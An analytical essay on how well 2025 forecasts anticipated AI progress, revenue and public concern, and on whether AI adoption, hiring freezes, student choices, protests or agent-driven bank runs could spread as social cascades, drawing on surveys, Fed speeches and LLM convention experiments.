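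In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant solving five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The jump was therefore smaller than it seemed, but it still came about five years earlier than the experts expected.

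Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. If others did the same, this one mistake could have made their forecasts too low on many benchmarks. Those misses would then be weaker evidence that people generally underestimate change than the same number of misses on unrelated subjects.

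### Revenue and public concern

The 421 forecasters predicted revenue much less accurately than test scores. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (current revenue scaled up to a full year) to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting point explains part of this miss, as it did for work hours. Forecasters read in the survey that the companies were earning $4.7 billion a year, but the figure for OpenAI was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which closes two-fifths of the gap.

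The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. They were probably extending past growth rates, and growth sped up. This is not a clear case of exponential growth bias, because they did expect revenue to multiply.

Forecasts for 2026 were also mostly too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had already reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its extremely fast pace, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. By contrast, Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

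The same enthusiasts who underestimated revenue also overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6 per cent did, up from about 0.4 per cent the year before. Some had expected job losses and worries about safety to push the figure above 5 per cent.

Americans could have been worried about AI despite that result, because someone can worry about it a great deal and still name the cost of living or immigration as the most important problem. But forecasters who understood the question still expected AI to rise up the list much faster than it did.

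### Jobs and output

Forecasters were right that AI would not greatly affect total employment or economic output by now. Todd predicted that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on jobs and productivity still appear small. They attribute a recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

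This forecast was easier than the others because most new technologies have no large effect within two years. It also doesn't show that forecasters know how long the effects will take.

Companies' own hopes are not a reliable guide either. Highfill and Samuels compared firms' reasons for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018, before today's chatbots, with what later happened in their industries. They found no statistically significant fall in labour's contribution to output growth in industries where firms had more often wanted to automate tasks. Productivity did grow faster in industries where firms had wanted to offer more goods or services. The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether the firms that adopted AI got what they wanted.

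### Whether adoption looks like a cascade

Some of these series have grown quickly, but speed alone does not make a change a cascade. The table compares their speeds by estimating how long each would take to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption. The estimates assume that the odds of adoption keep growing at the same rate as in the period shown, and that everyone eventually adopts. The figures for social media and computers come from Goldschlag's comparison with older technologies.

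| What Americans adopted | Change | Years from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by firms producing goods or services | 4.6% to 10%, early 2024 to September 2025 | 9 |
| Generative AI, used weekly by workers | 28.2% to 39.2%, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 16 |
| Social media, by adults | 5% to just over 40%, 2005 to 2010 | 9 |
| Computers, by workers | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984 to 1997 | 51 |

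AI is spreading much faster than office computers did, and firms are adopting it about as fast as people took up social media. The estimates depend on the assumed final level of adoption. If only 60 per cent of workers will ever use generative AI every week, the rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of that level would take about ten years instead of 16. Even that is slow compared with Leipzig in 1989, where the reported crowds made the same rise in three or four weeks.

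The survey of workers may have begun too late to measure the fastest growth. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly anyone was using generative AI at work. Less than two years later, 28 per cent of workers were using it weekly. Over a similar period after that, the share rose by only 11 percentage points. The first rise is steep enough to suggest a cascade, but ChatGPT was free to anyone with an internet connection, so millions of people could have started using it because of the same news, whether or not their colleagues had.

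Revenue has risen more steeply than use. Three companies were earning $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025, and two of them were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the share of American workers using generative AI rose only from 41 to 45 per cent. The revenue is worldwide, so the two measures are not strictly comparable, but new American users at work cannot account for much of its growth. Existing customers must have been spending more, or customers elsewhere joining very quickly. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's large investments. If so, revenue could rise steeply while most workplaces changed little.

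Bick and colleagues describe adoption in the United States as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70 per cent in only one in six. The share never exceeds 70 per cent for any individual task, so many people do the same work as AI users without using AI themselves.

They also found that people who start using AI for one task tend to use it for others. They think people may put effort into learning to use it where the benefits are obvious and then find other uses. This feedback could deepen adoption for years, but it happens within each person. It would contribute to a cascade only if each person's use also made colleagues or competitors more likely to start.

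The surveys can't show whether that is happening, because they record who uses AI, not why they started. A smooth national curve doesn't rule it out either. If a hundred offices each switched to AI within a week, but in different months, the national share would rise steadily even though every office had tipped. If half of all workers use AI for a task, half of offices may have switched completely, or every office may be evenly split. To tell these apart, researchers would need to survey whole teams repeatedly instead of scattered individuals.

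## Whether AI could set off social cascades, and how fast

AI could start a cascade in behavior other than the use of AI. Companies might stop hiring junior staff because their competitors have stopped, or depositors might empty a bank because everyone else's software is withdrawing money.

News about AI can cause a fast change without a cascade. Suppose 120 of 1,000 students drop a subject after reports that AI will take the jobs the subject leads to. The news may have persuaded all 120 directly. Or it may have persuaded 60, and every two departures led on average to one more, for the same total of 120. Enrolment figures would be identical, but if an adviser convinced ten of the students persuaded by the news to stay, the subject would keep ten students in the first case and twenty in the second.

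### Firms that follow their rivals

Competition on price can give a firm a threshold for adopting AI, even if its managers have no opinion about the technology. Suppose firms in an industry spend $100 to serve each customer and charge $105. AI reduces the cost to $80, but installing it is expensive and disruptive, so most firms put it off. The price falls by $2 for every tenth of the industry that adopts AI. Once a quarter of firms have adopted it, the others only break even, and any further adoption makes them lose money.

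Firms might also copy one another's hiring decisions. If investors ask why a competitor manages with fewer junior staff, a manager may stop hiring them before knowing whether AI can do the work.

Only 2 per cent of firms reported AI-related falls in employment in a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Of the firms using AI, 66 per cent used it solely to help people with their tasks. Falls in employment were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business, so they could spread as firms extend their use of AI.

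Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

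Those changes are small, but the survey could miss a coming cascade because it would not identify firms that will cut jobs only after their rivals do.

The evidence on young workers is harder to interpret. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI.

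The Danish result is evidence against the simplest explanation, in which each firm replaces its own juniors with AI. It is compatible with a cascade, because a firm can copy its rivals' hiring freeze without adopting AI. However, weaker demand for these firms' services could produce the same pattern. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in September 2026 that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labour market as a whole (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: ‘now is the time’ to prepare for AI-driven job losses*).

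The need to retrain staff and reorganise work would slow a cascade of AI adoption. Firms can freeze hiring without doing either, so junior hiring could change much faster than the way they work.

### Students who leave computer science

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Enrolment fell by 18 per cent over two years, which implies a drop of about 7 per cent in the first year. The decline therefore sped up, as it would early in a cascade, but worsening news about programming jobs alone could have had the same effect.

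A student whose friends are leaving may leave too, either to avoid staying without them or because they seem to know something. But each departure also means one fewer competitor for the remaining jobs, which is a reason to stay. If the second effect is stronger, the decline will limit itself.

A cascade in students' choice of subject can't move very quickly. Most students choose once, at a fixed time of year, so each round would take about a year. National totals can't show whether students are copying one another. To find out, researchers could compare universities whose graduates face the same job market, and check whether departures from a subject cluster among friends and former classmates.

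### Public opposition

Someone who worries about AI may keep quiet at a company that promotes it, and each colleague who objects makes it safer for the next to object. Politicians also respond to visible opposition, and their support may encourage more people to speak out. Opposition could grow faster than AI use because it doesn't depend on firms installing anything.

There is little direct evidence that AI is setting off a social cascade, and at the end of 2025 hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. Pollsters could look for a hidden majority by asking people for their own view of AI and their guess about other people's views, as researchers have done for climate change.

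Karger and colleagues found that the public supports broad measures to deal with AI's economic effects, including a job guarantee, which only 13.7 per cent of economists favour. This suggests voters might accept a stronger response than experts recommend. But people can support a policy in a survey without risking or giving up anything, so their answers are little evidence of how many would join a protest, or how many others would have to join first.

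A shock could also lead many people to protest at once. If a large employer replaced thousands of workers with AI in a day, the first demonstration would not be evidence that protest was spreading from person to person. Growth over the following weeks would be better evidence, unless further layoffs had given people a new reason to march.

### Deposits that software can move

AI agents, programs that can act on a customer's behalf, might make bank runs faster. In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), Barr warned that agents could detect differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move money by themselves, potentially accelerating "runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in WCBM's *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, 2026).

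These two triggers lead to different kinds of change. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo has warned that AI agents could move household cash from accounts paying 0.1 per cent, the national average, to accounts paying 3 to 5 per cent, according to *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At 4 per cent, $10,000 would earn $400 a year instead of $10. A household gains this whether or not others move their money, so even millions of such transfers would be independent reactions to the same interest rates.

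A bank that lost its cheap deposits could still face a true run. It might have to sell bonds at a loss, as Silicon Valley Bank did, and its uninsured depositors would then have reason to withdraw their money before others did.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it harder for AI agents to cause bank runs. Banks can also require proof that a customer approved a transfer. Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the bank had no way to verify the customer's consent, so some customers may be trying to use agents before banks are ready for them.

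Deposit insurance should slow a run by AI agents as it slows a run by people, since an agent acting for an insured household would have no more reason to withdraw money than the household itself. The danger is greater with large uninsured depositors. They can already send money by wire, so an agent would mainly save the time they spend noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

Agents might also act together without responding to one another. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern that traders using a few AI models, trained on overlapping data, could react similarly to news. If a thousand depositors' agents ran on the same model, one misleading headline could make them all withdraw at once. Correcting the headline might bring the money back, unless the withdrawals had already damaged the bank.

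Identical software could also make runs harder to predict. Goldstein and Pauzner's cutoff for runs depends on depositors having slightly different impressions of a bank. If all agents formed exactly the same impression, and could infer that the others had too, the cutoff would disappear. Both a run and no run would then be possible over a wide range of conditions, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

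### Conventions among language models

Experiments have shown that groups of AI agents can tip. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a naming game, usually in groups of 24. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a record of its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a group.

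Groups of agents settled on a shared letter with each of the four models tested, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. The agents' individual preferences did not always predict the group's choice. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with no history chose the two about equally often, but groups tended to settle on M.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups made up of one of the models switched from Q to M without any committed agents.

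Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the critical share can vary considerably from run to run in small groups but is stable in large ones. Even in large groups, it differs greatly between pairs of conventions.

These results don't show how easily people would change a norm, and Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. The agents had no jobs to lose and no attachment to a letter, and every group consisted of copies of one model. The range from 2 to 67 per cent is another reason for caution, because researchers could get very different answers about human tipping points by choosing different models. Shymanski and colleagues also cite warnings that language models behave inconsistently and with bias in social simulations.

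The experiments are more relevant to AI agents themselves. They show that testing one agent alone can miss how a group will behave. But the game rewarded agents for matching one another. An agent managing a bank account would gain from copying others' withdrawals only if those withdrawals threatened the bank, a situation the experiments didn't test.

### Slow institutions and sudden capabilities

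Researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually even if its capabilities jump. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a more capable system and its effects on society. Organisations have to learn how to use the system, and regulators may have to approve it. Many limits on AI's power are therefore external, and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

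Suppose a hospital needs two months to obtain a suitable AI system and 34 months to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. If a better system became available instantly, the hospital would save only two of the 36 months. Executives report small effects despite widespread use of AI, which fits the view that these later steps take most of the time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicts that AI will take over much of AI research, so that each generation of systems helps produce the next one sooner. People who agree can reply that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work in the hospital's 34 months, such as adapting software, training staff and preparing evidence for regulators. In less regulated industries, a new company could avoid retraining by building its business around AI, and rivals that waited might not survive. AI can also reach any office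 with an internet connection, whereas past technologies such as electricity needed new equipment in every building.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for the past three years. But those years are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do the work of getting itself adopted, because few firms have had systems capable of that. Forecasts made in 2025 have also mostly underestimated AI capabilities.

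Neither position settles whether there will be a social cascade. Even if hospitals adopt AI slowly, a student can leave computer science because of what AI might do in 2030, and depositors can withdraw their money because of a rumour. But if a system that outperformed most office staff became available to every firm on the same day, the firms might all switch independently, for their own reasons. That change would be abrupt but not a cascade, and forecasting it would mostly mean forecasting when the system would arrive.

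Narayanan and Kapoor also think social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. They note that a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues separated the two issues in a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute and others between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how capable AI would be by 2030, and what the economy would look like if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, costs no more and is just as reliable.

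On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table shows the median forecasts for mid-century. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62 per cent at the time of the forecasts.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
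|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

These changes are large but not explosive. Economists most often attributed the small effect of such capable AI on growth to slow and uneven diffusion, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario than their median suggests. Their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation in that scenario would be below 45 per cent in 2050.

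We can infer little about speed from the survey because its questions were about levels in 2030 and 2050. Participation could fall from 62 to 55 per cent by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or it could fall that far within months and then stay stable for two decades. It can change quickly, as it did during the pandemic, when it fell by more than three points between February and April 2020.

The survey's results also call for caution because only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed it, although weighting the economists' answers to resemble the wider profession made little difference. The survey also closed before most of 2026's advances in AI, so its odds of rapid progress may be out of date. Its forecasts of how rapid progress would affect the economy are probably less dated.

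### A forecast for junior hiring

Junior hiring suits a forecast with a deadline because official surveys and payroll records can track it. The question could be whether, by the end of 2030, a cascade of hiring freezes will start in at least one large American industry, with each freeze leading on average to more than one other.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a cascade starting in any year is 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, 5 per cent if it is moderate and 15 per cent if it is rapid. The chance of one starting in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is then about 8, 19 and 48 per cent respectively. Weighting these figures by the economists' odds for the three scenarios gives an overall chance of about 18 per cent.

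Doubling the odds of rapid progress raises that figure only to 23 per cent, while doubling the three annual chances raises it to 33 per cent. In this example, how firms would respond to AI matters more than how fast AI improves. Karger and colleagues found something similar among experts, who disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it.

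Forecasters need to estimate speed separately. In the threshold model with a bell curve, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent took about six rounds. A round is the time a firm takes to notice its rivals' freezes and change its own plans. If that takes three months to a year, the climb would last 18 months to six years. Forecasters might therefore give the climb an even chance of taking less than three years, and revise this if firms began to adjust recruitment automatically. They would also need to estimate a range for the share of firms that would eventually stop hiring juniors.

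Several observations would suggest that the cascade had begun:

- Firms whose use of AI had not changed would stop hiring juniors soon after their closest rivals did.
- Cuts would repeatedly exceed what executives had planned six months earlier.
- Freezes would spread fastest where the first firms to stop hiring had many direct competitors.

If hiring instead fell in many industries in the same month, a shared cause such as a recession or a powerful new AI model would be more likely. To tell the difference, researchers would need records of when each firm stopped hiring and which firms it competes with. If a round takes six months, a year of such data might be enough to detect the pattern while most of the industry was still recruiting.
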